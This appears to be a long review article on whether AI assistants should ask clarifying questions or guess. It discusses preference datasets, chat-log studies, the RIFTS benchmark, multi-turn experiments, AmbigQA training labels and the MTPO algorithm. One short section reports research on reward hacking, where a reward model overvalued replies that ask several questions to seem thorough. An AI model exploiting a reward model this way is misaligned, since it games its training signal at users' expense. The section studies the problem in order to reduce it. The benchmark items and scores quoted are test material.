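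The two audits seem to disagree about PRISM, where follow-up questions score −5 points in one and +0.04 in the other. Length may be part of the reason, because PRISM's annotators favoured longer replies and only Movva and colleagues controlled for this. In the other audit, a reply that ended with a question may have won because it was long. The audits also measured different traits, since a question at the end of a reply may be an offer to continue, while a question "to clarify or elaborate" may replace part of the answer.

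Newer models don't show a uniform trend away from questions either. Findeis and colleagues compared how often models ended with a follow-up question, relative to GPT-4o, on 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5-Chat scored +0.46, but its successor GPT-5.1-Chat scored only +0.07. Claude Opus 4.7 scored +0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −0.10. The weak preferences in the public datasets can hardly explain differences this large, which probably reflect choices by the companies. Many of these questions are probably offers of further help, so a high score doesn't mean that a model asks before guessing.

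### Reward models that overvalue questions

A reward model can also reward questions too much. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that finds faults in replies during training and adds penalties for them. In a clinical counselling task, the method accepted 15 distinct penalties, at least three of them for questions. Two apply when a reply asks several questions at once, which makes it seem thorough but overwhelms the person answering. These penalties suggest that the reward model had scored such replies too highly, but they don't show how often or by how much.

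The third penalty applies to a single question that offers two or more answers. This may make sense in counselling, where a list of options can steer what someone says about their feelings. When someone is asking for information, the same rule would penalise useful questions such as "Men's or women's?"

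## WildChat and Bing Chat: what follows when the assistant does not ask

Preference datasets show which replies raters choose, but not what happens to users when an assistant guesses. Chat logs provide some evidence of this. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compares three sets of English conversations. The first is 55,344 WildChat conversations with OpenAI models, one per user, from people who agreed to share them in return for free access. The second is 13,100 conversations with Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant, which also ran on OpenAI models. The third is 490 booking dialogues from MultiWOZ, each between two people, one playing the assistant.

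### Labelling the turns

GPT-4o-mini labelled every turn. A turn could move the conversation on, for instance with a follow-up question, or it could be a clarification, which here includes users asking what the assistant meant as well as clarifying questions. It could also be an "overresponse", which gives more than the other person reasonably asked for. Corrective turns cover repairs ("I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python") and reformulations, where users put the same request in other words.

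Three of the researchers labelled 108 messages by hand to check GPT-4o-mini's labels. They reached a kappa of 0.71, but only after discussing their disagreements, many of which were about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. Against the agreed labels, GPT-4o-mini's F1 score averaged 0.75. F1 combines the share of true cases that a labeller finds with the share of its labels that are right. For clarification it was 0.67, based on only seven cases. GPT-4o-mini would get that score by finding five of the seven and wrongly labelling three other messages as clarifications.

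Because clarifications are so rare, false positives matter a lot. If GPT-4o-mini wrongly marked one assistant turn in 100 as a clarification and the measured rate were 2%, half of the marked turns would be errors.

### Who asks, and who corrects

The AI assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns and overresponded in 45%. The study's text gives 18% of user turns as repairs and 5% as reformulations, but it also says that another figure, 10.7%, is higher than the repair rate, so the 18% and 5% may be swapped. Either way, repairs and reformulations together make up 23% of user turns, compared with 7% in MultiWOZ.

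Among WildChat users with more than one session, 10.7% of sessions began with the user repairing or rephrasing a request from the previous half hour. A whole-dialogue label on the abandoned conversation would miss that correction, because the user made it in a new one.

Shaikh and colleagues' main finding is that AI assistants were three times less likely to clarify than people, but the people were the users, who clarified in 6% of turns. A user asking what an answer meant is doing something different from an assistant asking what a request meant, so the gap doesn't show that the assistant asks too little. The human assistants in MultiWOZ are a better comparison, and they clarified in 2% of turns, the same rate as the AI assistants.

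This doesn't mean that AI assistants asked as often as they should have. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the AI assistants, but only 1.7 times as many as the human ones. Human assistants also overresponded in only 5% of turns. However, booking a table is a narrower task than most of what people ask a chatbot to do. Someone taking a booking has to ask about dates and prices, and the labelling scheme would probably count many of those questions as follow-ups. Shaikh and colleagues also warn that the differences between the datasets make direct comparison difficult.

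The 45% figure doesn't measure over-compliance, since an assistant that sensibly answers two readings of a request may be overresponding by this definition. Corrections are a better measure. The chance of a corrective user turn started at 0.12 in WildChat and 0.08 in Bing Chat, so visible trouble was fairly common from the beginning. But some users were correcting mistakes that no question would have prevented, and others never noticed a wrong guess or left without correcting it. We therefore can't determine from the logs how many requests a clarifying question would have improved.

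### Corrections that follow corrections

After a corrective user turn, the chance that the user's next turn would also be corrective rose to 0.30 in WildChat and 0.32 in Bing Chat. Shaikh and colleagues interpret this as early failures making later ones more likely. An assistant that guesses wrong might build on its mistake, and a third-position repair ("No, I meant...") might not fully undo it.

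Hard tasks could produce the same numbers without any such effect. If one conversation in five were hard, with a 40% chance of a correction at every user turn, and the rest were easy, with a 5% chance, the overall chance of a correction would be 12%. Most conversations with one correction would be hard, so the chance of another correction at the next user turn would be 28%, close to the 30% in WildChat, even though no correction made the next more likely. Separating the two explanations would require changing the assistant's early replies while keeping the task the same.

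### The RIFTS benchmark

Shaikh and colleagues also built a test of whether models ask at the right time. They first trained a forecaster, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, to predict from a user's message what kind of turn the user would take next, without seeing the assistant's reply. Each training example paired a message with a marker for the kind of turn that came next. The forecaster scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, meaning it would rank a message that led to a given kind of turn above one that didn't about 61% of the time.

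The benchmark, RIFTS, consists of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat for which the forecaster was confident and right. If the user then corrected or clarified something, as happened after "I need to remove a heart", the model must ask for clarification to pass. If the user built on the answer, the model should ask a follow-up question, and in the remaining cases it should do neither.

Seven models averaged 23.23%, below the 33% expected from choosing among the three options at random. They passed 96.09% of the tasks that needed no question, but an average of only 2.22% in the other categories. The newest model was o3-mini, so these scores are weak evidence about the assistants of late 2026.

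The mix of tasks makes the overall score hard to interpret. Of the 578 requests in the test set, 291 call for clarification and 139 for no question at all, which allows us to work out what two very crude strategies would score:

| Strategy | RIFTS score |
|---|---|
| Never asking anything | 24% |
| Average of the seven models | 23.23% |
| Choosing at random | 33% |
| Always asking for clarification | 50% |
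| Llama 3.1 8B with a forecaster-triggered prompt | 54.48% |

The last row shows Shaikh and colleagues' own remedy. They added an instruction to ask for clarification when the forecaster predicted trouble, and one to ask a follow-up question when it predicted that the user would build on the answer. This more than doubled Llama's score, but it scored only about four points more than always asking for clarification. The test also favours the remedy, because they used similar forecasters to select the test requests and to decide when to add an instruction.

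A later correction from the user doesn't always mean the assistant should have asked a question, either. In one request in the correction category, the user wants a prediction for a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion. A model without current information couldn't do much better by asking which match the user meant. RIFTS is good evidence that the models of 2024 and early 2025 almost never asked before answering, but weaker evidence of how often they should have asked.

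### Requests that arrive in pieces

The logs don't include correct answers, so they can't be used to measure how much harm a wrong early assumption does. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured this with tasks that have correct answers. They took about 600 instructions from existing benchmarks in six areas: Python functions, database queries, software commands, school mathematics, table captions, and summaries. They split each instruction into pieces that a user might reveal one at a time.

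In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he will take to accumulate 60. The simulated user opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and supplies the numbers over the following turns. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will get 3 hours. The right answer is 5, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

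GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose whichever piece of the instruction best fitted the conversation, so it could answer a question from the assistant with the relevant detail. Fifteen models attempted every task ten times in each of three conditions: the original instruction, all the pieces together in one message, and the pieces spread over several turns. On average, spreading the pieces out cut scores by 39% relative to the original instruction. Giving all the pieces at once kept 95.1% of the original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. GPT-4.1's score fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries.

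Models did worse when the instruction arrived in pieces, mostly because they became less consistent. The same model with the same facts could get a task right in one conversation and wrong in the next. Laban and colleagues compared each model's good runs on a task (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). Good runs got only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100.

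Splitting an instruction across two messages was enough to cause this. In a smaller experiment with 31 complex instructions, it widened GPT-4o's gap between good and bad runs from 19 to 49 points. But neither of the two models tested on translation got noticeably worse when a document arrived two sentences at a time, presumably because a new sentence rarely changes the translation of an earlier one. Models seem to have trouble when they have to revise an answer, which is also what a user asks for when correcting a wrong guess.

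### What early answers cost

Laban and colleagues attribute the loss partly to models answering too soon. In the Python and mathematics tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, against 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. They could not run this comparison on the other four tasks because the models nearly always attempted an answer immediately.

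The 33.5-point difference probably overstates the harm from answering early. Nobody assigned models to answer early or late, so the problems they answered early may have differed from the rest. Problems with more pieces may be harder, and they also give an attempt more chances to count as early.

A better comparison is between repeating all the facts at the end of a conversation and giving them in a new one. On four tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the user gave the facts in separate messages, and 76.6 when the user then listed them all in a final message. With the same list in a new conversation, it scored 90.9. The model had all the facts in one message in both of the last two cases, so the 14-point difference must come from the earlier conversation, including the model's own attempts. This is why Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new chat when one goes wrong.

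In this experiment, the simulated user reveals another piece of the request on each turn whether or not the assistant asks, so a clarifying question brings little information that wouldn't have come anyway. It mainly keeps the assistant from committing to an answer too early. A real user who thinks the request is already clear might never supply the missing detail unless the assistant asks. In one study that Laban and colleagues cite, people who had complete instructions to pass on through a chat interface gave all the details only 34% of the time.

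The scoring also favors guessing. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues' 2026 conference version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* explains that a conversation ends as soon as any attempt is correct and receives the score of its best attempt. The model therefore loses no points for a wrong guess and can try again, yet the scores still fell. Telling the models that the request would probably be incomplete and spread over several turns raised scores by only about 1%. The conference version calls the experiment a stress test, and we shouldn't read the 39% as the loss ordinary users experience.

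### A reply, and newer models

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, object that the simulated user is too passive. When the model assumes something wrong, this user just supplies the next detail, and the model may take that as approval. A real user would often say "No, I meant...". Liu and colleagues also argue that guessing early is rational for a model whose training rewards helpfulness and penalises evasive replies. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the training.

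Liu and colleagues tested a remedy in which a second model, the "mediator", rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the assistant answers. On four of the tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged 91.1 with full instructions and 48.5 when they came in separate pieces (the paper prints the first average as 92.7, which doesn't match its own task scores). The mediator raised the lower score to 72.6, recovering more than half the loss without asking the user anything. In this benchmark the user has supplied everything by the end of the conversation, so the mediator's success suggests that the models had the information and used it badly. Liu and colleagues instead attribute the loss to information missing from the conversation.

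Newer models do somewhat better overall. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the test on recent models and found an average loss of 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python. In September, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared old and new models and found that GPT-4o lost 19.3 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar drop outside the original six tasks, in question answering with and without document retrieval.

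### Changing the early replies

Li and colleagues also ran the kind of experiment needed to follow up on the WildChat figures. They took finished conversations, replaced every assistant reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the same model write the final answer again. The task stayed the same, so any systematic change in the score had to come from the earlier replies.

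On the tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) turned into successes, and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) turned into failures. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice, even at its least random setting. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the strongest effects from a related experiment, 43 came out the same way all three times. That is stable enough to conclude that early replies cause some later failures that difficulty alone can't explain.

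Across all tasks and models, however, replacing the earlier replies with "Acknowledged" raised scores by just 2.7 points, roughly a seventh of the average loss from receiving the request in pieces. One reason is that earlier replies can also contain useful work. Without them, scores for software commands rose by 22.3 points, but scores for Python fell by 13.3, perhaps because the models had been improving a draft. The small average gain also sets a limit on what asking could achieve here, because "Acknowledged" commits the assistant to nothing, much like a clarifying question, and most of the loss remained.

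Li and colleagues kept the user's messages fixed, so their method can't show how a real user would have responded to a different reply. For the same reason, it doesn't settle how much of the pattern in WildChat comes from early failure and how much from hard tasks.

### When a correction doesn't work

Guessing can be slower than asking only if corrections sometimes fail, and experiments in *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) suggest that they do. Eight models received dialogues in which the user withdrew or replaced parts of a request. They fully solved fewer tasks than when they received the final request at once, because withdrawn details kept affecting their answers. Giving the models an accurate statement of what the user finally wanted narrowed the gap but did not close it.

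To add this to the earlier arithmetic, let s be the chance that a correction works, and count the conversation as worth nothing if the correction fails. Guessing is then worth p + (1 − p)s(1 − r). Suppose p = 0.6, and a question and a correction each lower the conversation's value by 0.1. If corrections always work, guessing is worth 0.96 and asking 0.90. If they work 70% of the time, guessing is worth about 0.85, so asking is better. The two are equal when corrections work about 83% of the time.

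This assumes that the assistant always uses the answer to its question correctly, but that answer is a new detail in a later message, which these models handle badly. If the assistant gives the right final answer only 90% of the time after asking, asking is worth 0.81 and guessing is again the better choice.

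## AmbigQA: labels given after the user has answered

Two-turn labels are given after the assistant's final answer, so they reflect how well it uses the reply to its question. Zhang and colleagues trained three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B) with such labels and tested them on AmbigQA.

AmbigQA is a set of real Google searches. Annotators marked the ambiguous ones and gave an answer for each interpretation. The Louisville question comes from this dataset, which Su and Cardie also used. The test has 788 unambiguous questions with one answer each and 1,172 ambiguous questions with an average of 3.7 answers each.

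### From a question to a label

Labelling starts with a search question and the different answers annotators gave to it. Each distinct answer represents one simulated user who expects it. One model, already trained on examples to ask clarifying questions, proposes six of them, and another model gives a single direct answer.

A language model then simulates each user's reply to each clarifying question. It sees the search question, the clarifying question and the answer that user expects. An answering model reads the exchange and gives a final answer. A clarifying question's score is the share of users whose final answer exactly matches the one they expected, and a direct answer's score is the share of users who expected it. The response with the higher score is labelled as preferred, and a tie between a clarifying question and a direct answer goes to the direct answer. DPO then trains the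 assistant on these pairs.

In a poster, Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with three users who ask who the highest-paid football player is. Two mean soccer and one means American football.

| Assistant's first reply | Users who end up with the right answer |
|---|---|
| Cristiano Ronaldo | 2 of 3 |
| Joe Burrow | 1 of 3 |
| A question about which sport | 3 of 3 |
| A question about which period | 2 of 3 |

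In the poster's hypothetical example of next-reply labels, two users vote for Ronaldo, one votes for Burrow, and nobody votes for either clarifying question. With two-turn labels, the question about the sport wins. The question about the period does no better than answering Ronaldo at once, because the user replies "Currently" and then gets the same answer. Two-turn labels can therefore distinguish a useful question from a useless one.

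### The comparison with Starling

The main experiment compares two-turn labels with Starling-RM-7B, a ready-made reward model trained on 3.8 million next-reply comparisons. The results are F1 scores out of 100, which measure how well the assistant's set of answers matches the set that users expect. When the assistant asks a question, a final answer counts only if it is right for the user who received it.

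| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, before preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, trained on Starling's rankings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on two-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Two-turn labels beat Starling by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Starling's rankings helped Llama 2 a little and made almost no difference to the other two models. All the assistants in the last three rows always ask, and both kinds of label were used only to compare clarifying questions with each other. The experiment therefore shows that Starling is poor at picking useful questions, but it doesn't test whether next-reply labels favour a guess over a question.

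The two kinds of label differ in the information they use as well as in their timing. The two-turn scores check for a match with the expected answers, much as the test does, whereas Starling ranks questions without access to those answers. A fairer control would show a next-reply rater the list of expected answers and ask which question would best distinguish between them. If that rater did as well as the two-turn scores, the advantage would come from knowing what users might mean, and waiting for the second turn would be unnecessary.

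Waiting for the user's answer doesn't guarantee a better label either. Zhang and colleagues also ranked questions by the probability the answering model assigned to the expected answers once it had the users' replies. With Llama 2 this version scored 27.2, slightly below Starling, though with Llama 3 it reached 35.9.

For Llama 2, the examples that first taught it to ask clarifying questions mattered about as much as the labels. Half of the examples came from possible answers listed by human annotators, and half from possible answers guessed by a model. Two-turn training reached 32.8 with both halves, but 25.9 or 28.3 with only one.

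### Why always asking scored best

All three models got their highest F1 when they always asked. One reason is that F1 doesn't count the burden of the extra turn, which Zhang and colleagues report separately as a number of turns. In the earlier notation, c is zero, so asking lowers the score only if it makes the final answer worse. For Llama 2, always asking beats always answering by 11.7 points, so it would stay ahead with any smaller penalty per question. Of the penalties Berant and colleagues used in training, always asking would stay ahead at 0 and 2 points per question but fall behind at 20.

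F1 also limits how high a single direct answer can score on an ambiguous question. If users expect four different answers, one correct answer has perfect precision but covers only a quarter of them, so its F1 is 40. Zhang and colleagues therefore also let the direct models give as many answers as the annotators had listed. This barely helped, raising Llama 2's F1 from 21.1 to 21.4.

Neither reason explains why asking *raised* scores on unambiguous questions, which have one reading and one expected answer. Llama 2 scored 25.4 on these when it answered directly and 38.3 when it always asked. Llama 3's score rose from 31.2 to 42.9, and Gemma's from 26.1 to 40.7. Two-turn labels even beat Starling by more on these questions (about 7 points with each model) than on the ambiguous ones (2.5 to 5 points).

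### A simulated user who knows the answer

Someone who has asked a clear question has little to add when an assistant asks what they meant, but the simulated user in this test had more to add because it had access to the expected answer. GPT-4 played the user, with an instruction not to include that answer in its reply. A filter also caught any reply that contained the whole answer and counted that user's result as wrong, but a reply with only part of the answer could still pass.

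In one example, the user wants to know when the film of *Sea of Monsters* came out. The model that answers directly gave a date in 2010. The trained assistant asked whether the user meant the film released in 2013 or the one released in 2022. The simulated user chose 2013, and the assistant gave the right date, August 7, 2013. A real person looking up the date might well not have known the year. Another example is about the number of islands in Micronesia. The direct answer was 600. When the trained assistant was used, the simulated user said it meant "all the islands and islets", and the assistant gave exactly the expected answer, "607 islands and islet".

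The assistant may have learned from two-turn labels to ask for hints. The simulator that wrote replies for the training labels also knew the expected answers, and Zhang and colleagues describe the filter only for the test. A question that offers two possible years could then score highly because the user's reply gives away part of the answer. This would explain why the labels helped most on questions that needed no clarification. Hints don't explain every success, though. In one example, the assistant asked which platform the user had in mind for an episode of a video game, and the user replied "all platforms". The reply contained no information about the release date, but the assistant then gave the correct date, whereas the direct answer was wrong.

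Later experiments used simulated users who know less. Berant and colleagues told theirs which reading of the question was intended, but not the answer. On their version of AmbigQA, making Gemma 2 9B ask a clarifying question every time, without further training, raised its F1 from 14.3 to 16.3 on ambiguous questions but lowered it from 35.6 to 31.9 on unambiguous ones.

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) had GPT-4o play the user and told it that it did not know the answer and must not mention any figures. They used PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial reports in which roughly 16% of the questions are ambiguous. Always asking a clarifying question lowered an untrained model's F1 from 31.2 to 17.7.

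The models in these two comparisons were not trained to ask clarifying questions, so their questions were probably worse than those of Zhang and colleagues' assistants. That could account for some of the difference. Still, hints probably produced part of the gain on unambiguous questions. Retesting the trained assistants with a user who knows only the intended reading would show how much of the gain came from hints.

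### Ties and averages

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of the assistant that can either ask or answer. Here direct answers do compete with questions, and the outcome can depend on how many users each label covers and how ties are handled.

Suppose a guess is right for 60% of users, asking leads to a right answer for 90%, and the two outcomes are independent. If the labels are based on averages over many users, the clarifying question always gets the preferred label.

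If each label instead comes from one user, only asking succeeds for 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of users, and only guessing succeeds for 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%. Both succeed for 54% and both fail for 4%, so 58% of comparisons are ties. The last column shows how much higher a Bradley-Terry reward model would score the question than the guess.

| How the pairs are labelled | Pairs that asking wins | Lead for asking |
|---|---|---|
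| One user, ties go to the direct answer | 36% | −0.6 |
| One user, ties split evenly | 65% | +0.6 |
| One user, ties left out | 86% | +1.8 |
| Average over many users | 100% | no upper limit |

Labels on the same conversations punish the clarifying question under the first rule and reward it under the other three. Averaging each label over even a few users makes a large difference. If ties still go to the direct answer, asking wins 55% of comparisons with two users per label, 66% with three and 79% with five.

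Neither averaging nor the tie rule sets the right threshold for asking. If a question always works, and r and c keep their earlier values of 0.5 and 0.1, asking is better when the guess has less than an 80% chance of being right. With one user per label and ties going to the direct answer, the question wins most comparisons only if the guess is wrong more than half the time, so the assistant would ask too rarely. Averaging over many users would make it ask too often, as in the earlier example where nine in ten users meant the men's team.

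Zhang and colleagues average over users, but most of their labels are each based on a single user. They made the labels from NQ-Open, the larger collection of searches behind AmbigQA, and only about 10% of NQ-Open's training questions have more than one distinct answer. So for most questions, the first row of the table is closer to their method than the last row is.

When a question has several answers, each answer counts as one user, no matter how many annotators gave it. If four annotators took the Louisville question to be about the men's team and one took it to be about the women's, guessing the men's team would score 50%, not 80%. Zhang and Choi argue in *Clarify When Necessary* that the decision to ask should depend on whether one reading is dominant, but this count discards that information.

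It can also treat a difference in format as a difference in meaning. NQ-Open's annotators gave the weight of a 2004 Chevrolet Cavalier in both kilograms and pounds. Those answers would be assigned to two different users, and a direct answer in either unit would be counted as wrong for one of them.

For each search question, Berant and colleagues' method finds the type of response (asking, answering or listing several answers) with the highest average reward over all the readings, so that the assistant doesn't learn from lucky guesses. To test the effect of averaging, they also trained on the single best conversation instead. The average reward on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions after one round was then −11.5, compared with 2.0 with averaging. On PACIFIC it hardly changed (44.8 against 45.8). F1 on the ambiguous AmbigQA questions was a point higher without averaging, so the lower reward must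 have come from penalties for extra questions and longer answers, and lucky guesses don't seem to have been the main problem.

### A model free to ask or answer

When Zhang and colleagues let the assistant choose between asking and answering directly, training on two-turn labels made it ask more often, even though ties went to the direct answer. Llama 2 asked for clarification on about 12% of the test questions before preference training and about 56% afterwards. Llama 3 rose from 40% to 57% and Gemma from 43% to 61%. The experiment used only one tie rule, so it doesn't show how much more the models would have asked under another.

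The tie rule may have mattered less than in the illustration because these models were so often wrong. In most of their ties, both answers were probably wrong, and the rule then favours the one given without a question, which at least saves the user a turn.

When Llama 2 could either ask or answer, it scored 24.3 with an average of 1.56 assistant turns, which is better than always answering (21.1 in one turn) but far below always asking (32.8 in two). Sending a random 56% of the questions to the always-asking Llama 2 and the rest to the always-answering one would score higher, about 27.7, with the same average number of turns. The model that does both must therefore be worse than the other two at asking, answering or both, so its score is a poor guide to what selective asking could achieve.

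To measure the benefit of choosing when to ask, Zhang and colleagues made the combined model ask at random, but equally often. Its score fell from 24.3 to 23.4, so its own choices had added 0.9 points. Those choices matched the annotators' judgement of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

A separate model trained to recognise ambiguity agreed with the annotators more often, at 59.0%, but F1 was slightly lower, at 23.9, when that model decided when to ask. Ambiguity is a good reason to ask a clarifying question only if the assistant can use the answer.

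### When a good question leads to a bad answer

A two-turn label for a clarifying question is based on the final answer, so it depends partly on the model that gives that answer. Zhang and colleagues used a separate answering model in the main experiment. When they used one model for both asking and answering, F1 fell from 32.8 to 28.7 for Llama 2 and by about 2 points for the other models.

Answering was a bigger obstacle in Su and Healey's *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026). They fine-tuned two models on PACIFIC. Llama 3 8B then asked for clarification on about 68% of the ambiguous questions, and Qwen2.5 7B on about 71%. But when the models asked, they reached the right final answer only 28% and 18% of the time, respectively. Some of these failures came from bad questions, because the simulated user gave no useful reply if the model asked about the wrong thing. In others, the model may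 have asked a good question and then misread the table or made an arithmetic mistake. A two-turn label counts both kinds of failure against the question. That is reasonable while the assistant can't use the reply, but the label will be out of date once the assistant gets better at answering.

An assistant also has to ask some clarifying questions during training before a label on the outcome can reward them. Zhang and colleagues ensured this by generating six clarifying questions for every search. Li and colleagues started with a model that never asked any. When they rewarded it only for the accuracy of its final answer, it learned to ask for clarification on only 8.7% of the ambiguous questions in PACIFIC.

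They then added a bonus for asking about questions that annotators had marked as ambiguous, and a penalty for not asking about those or for asking about clear ones. The model now asked about 76.3% of the ambiguous questions, and its overall F1 rose from 68.3 to 74.4. It also asked about 16.7% of the clear ones, up from 3.5%. Rewarding the outcome alone was not enough here, and the added bonus and penalty required annotators to have labelled the ambiguity in advance.

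### Short answers, one question and no human raters

Zhang and colleagues tested factual questions with answers of a few words, which a program can mark right or wrong by exact matching. That method can't measure whether an essay or a travel plan is partly what the user wanted. The assistant could ask only one question, so it couldn't recover from a bad one. It also couldn't reply with a separate answer for each interpretation of the user's question.

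Zhang and colleagues designed the procedure so that human annotators could use it, but no person judged the finished exchanges in their experiment. They used a match with the expected answer instead. A human rater might mark down a correct answer that came after a pointless question, or forgive a wrong guess that was easy to correct.

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) go beyond short answers and single questions. They removed some details from real requests of many kinds and allowed up to ten turns. Their simulated user reveals a missing detail only when the assistant asks for it. The training reward depends on the details the assistant recovers and how well its final answer covers them. After training, Qwen3.5-27B asked clarifying questions on 88% of requests with an unclear goal, up from 1.6%, but on only 5.2% of complete requests.

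Zhang, Bao and colleagues also tested models on AmbigQA, where GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on only 5.1% of the ambiguous questions. Their trained Qwen did so on 16.3% and their trained Gemma 3 27B on 34.4%, both up from 1.1%, without any training on AmbigQA. The effect was weaker than on the dataset they were trained on, and the user was again simulated.

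## Education Dialogue: labels that compare two complete conversations

Two-turn labels cover a conversation only up to the assistant's reply to the user's answer. Lang and colleagues had a judge compare two finished conversations, because later turns can change how good an earlier one was. This applies to a request for details, and also to a seller's opening price, which can look far too high until it turns out to be part of a good bargaining strategy.

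Few existing datasets could test this argument. According to *MUSIC* (2025), multi-turn preference datasets often contain pairs of conversations that differ only in the last turn. Lang and colleagues created their own data for a task called Education Dialogue.

### A teacher who doesn't know how the student learns

The assistant plays a teacher who has to teach a student one topic, such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution. Each student prefers to learn through discussion, lectures, hands-on activities, or stories and games, but the teacher doesn't know which. A student who is taught the wrong way may get rude, anxious or frustrated, may adapt, or may simply tell the teacher. The teacher's choice resembles the one in the Louisville example, because the student knows something that would change the best reply and the teacher can ask or guess. "How do you like to learn?" isn't quite a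 clarifying question, though, since the student hasn't asked for anything yet.

Gemini Ultra, a Google model, generated sample conversations of roughly 10 to 15 turns. Lang and colleagues trained two small T5 language models on them, one to play the teacher and the other the student. The two models then generated new conversations with each other, and Gemini compared these in pairs to produce the labels.

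Gemini was instructed to judge more than whether the student had understood the topic. By those instructions, a good teacher explains things clearly and enthusiastically and encourages questions and participation, and a good lesson leaves the student comfortable asking for clarification, offering ideas and disagreeing. The instructions didn't include the student's preferred way of learning, so Gemini could detect a mismatch with the teaching only if the student revealed that preference during the conversation.

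### From a finished conversation to a single reply

The label covers the whole conversation, but training has to change individual replies. Let x be the conversation so far and y the teacher's next reply. Suppose teacher π gives this reply and then carries on to the end. The preference-based Q-function is the chance that the judge prefers the result to a conversation held by a comparison teacher, π′, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, μ:

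Q(x, y) = E[ P(finished conversation preferred to π′) − α × (sum of KL(π ‖ μ) from this turn on) ]

E averages over the possible continuations of the conversation, and KL measures drift, as in ordinary reinforcement learning from preferences. The comparison teacher starts from the beginning of the lesson, so a reply is judged against conversations that went differently from the start.

The main algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), uses the current teacher as its own opponent. Each update changes the probability of a reply as follows, where η controls the size of the step:

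new π(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x)^(αη) × π(y | x)^(1 − αη) × e^(η Q(x, y))

Replies with a high Q become more likely, while the first factor pulls the teacher back towards the starting model. Lang and colleagues prove that the exact version of MTPO converges to a Nash equilibrium. Here, that is a teacher that no other teacher beats more than half the time, once the drift penalty is included. This target makes sense even if preferences are circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), which no single reward score could represent. The version for language models approximates the exact one.

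Such labels would teach an assistant to ask about the Louisville teams when asking has a higher Q than guessing. Let w be the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the asking conversation to the guessing one. If we ignore any difference in later drift, the Q of asking exceeds that of guessing by w − 0.5, however often the assistant currently asks. In the earlier example with p = 0.6, the asking conversation won only when the guess was wrong, so w = 0.4 and MTPO teaches the assistant to guess.

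Now suppose the judge barely minds an extra turn, and picks the question over a correct guess 40% of the time and over a wrong guess 90% of the time. Then w = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.6, and MTPO teaches the assistant to ask. This result depends, as it would with a Bradley-Terry model, on judges agreeing more often about large differences than about small ones.

A second experiment suggests that this can work. A simulated car dealer tried to sell at the highest price, and Lang and colleagues generated preferences from the prices with a Bradley-Terry model, which made choices more predictable when the price difference was larger. MTPO used only the preferences but scored 57.1, almost as high as the 58.4 of an algorithm that used the prices. Real judges' inconsistencies may not follow this pattern.

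The drift penalty can also preserve the starting model's habit of guessing. At equilibrium, the odds of asking are the starting model's odds multiplied by e^((w − 0.5)/α). If the starting model asks 1% of the time and w = 0.6, the trained assistant asks about 3% of the time when α = 0.1, but more than 99% of the time when α = 0.01. Lang and colleagues tried values from 0.0025 to 0.1 and chose 0.01 or less.

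### Whole conversations against single replies

These methods were mainly compared with a teacher trained on next-reply labels. To produce each label, Gemini received the conversation so far and two possible replies, and predicted which reply would lead to the better interaction. A reward model was trained on these choices, and the teacher was trained to maximise the reward model's score for each reply. This is single-turn RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), although here the feedback came from Gemini.

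Lang and colleagues trained two kinds of teacher on whole-dialogue labels. Multi-turn RLHF uses a Bradley-Terry reward model that scores finished conversations. MTPO-τ is a variant of MTPO whose opponent is a blend of the current teacher and the starting model. Gemini then judged 1,000 conversations from each teacher, with these results:

| Comparison | Win rate, 770-million-parameter model | Win rate, 3-billion-parameter model |
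|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The 95.1% may be a misprint for 93.1%, because the same table gives the single-turn teacher 6.9% of those comparisons.

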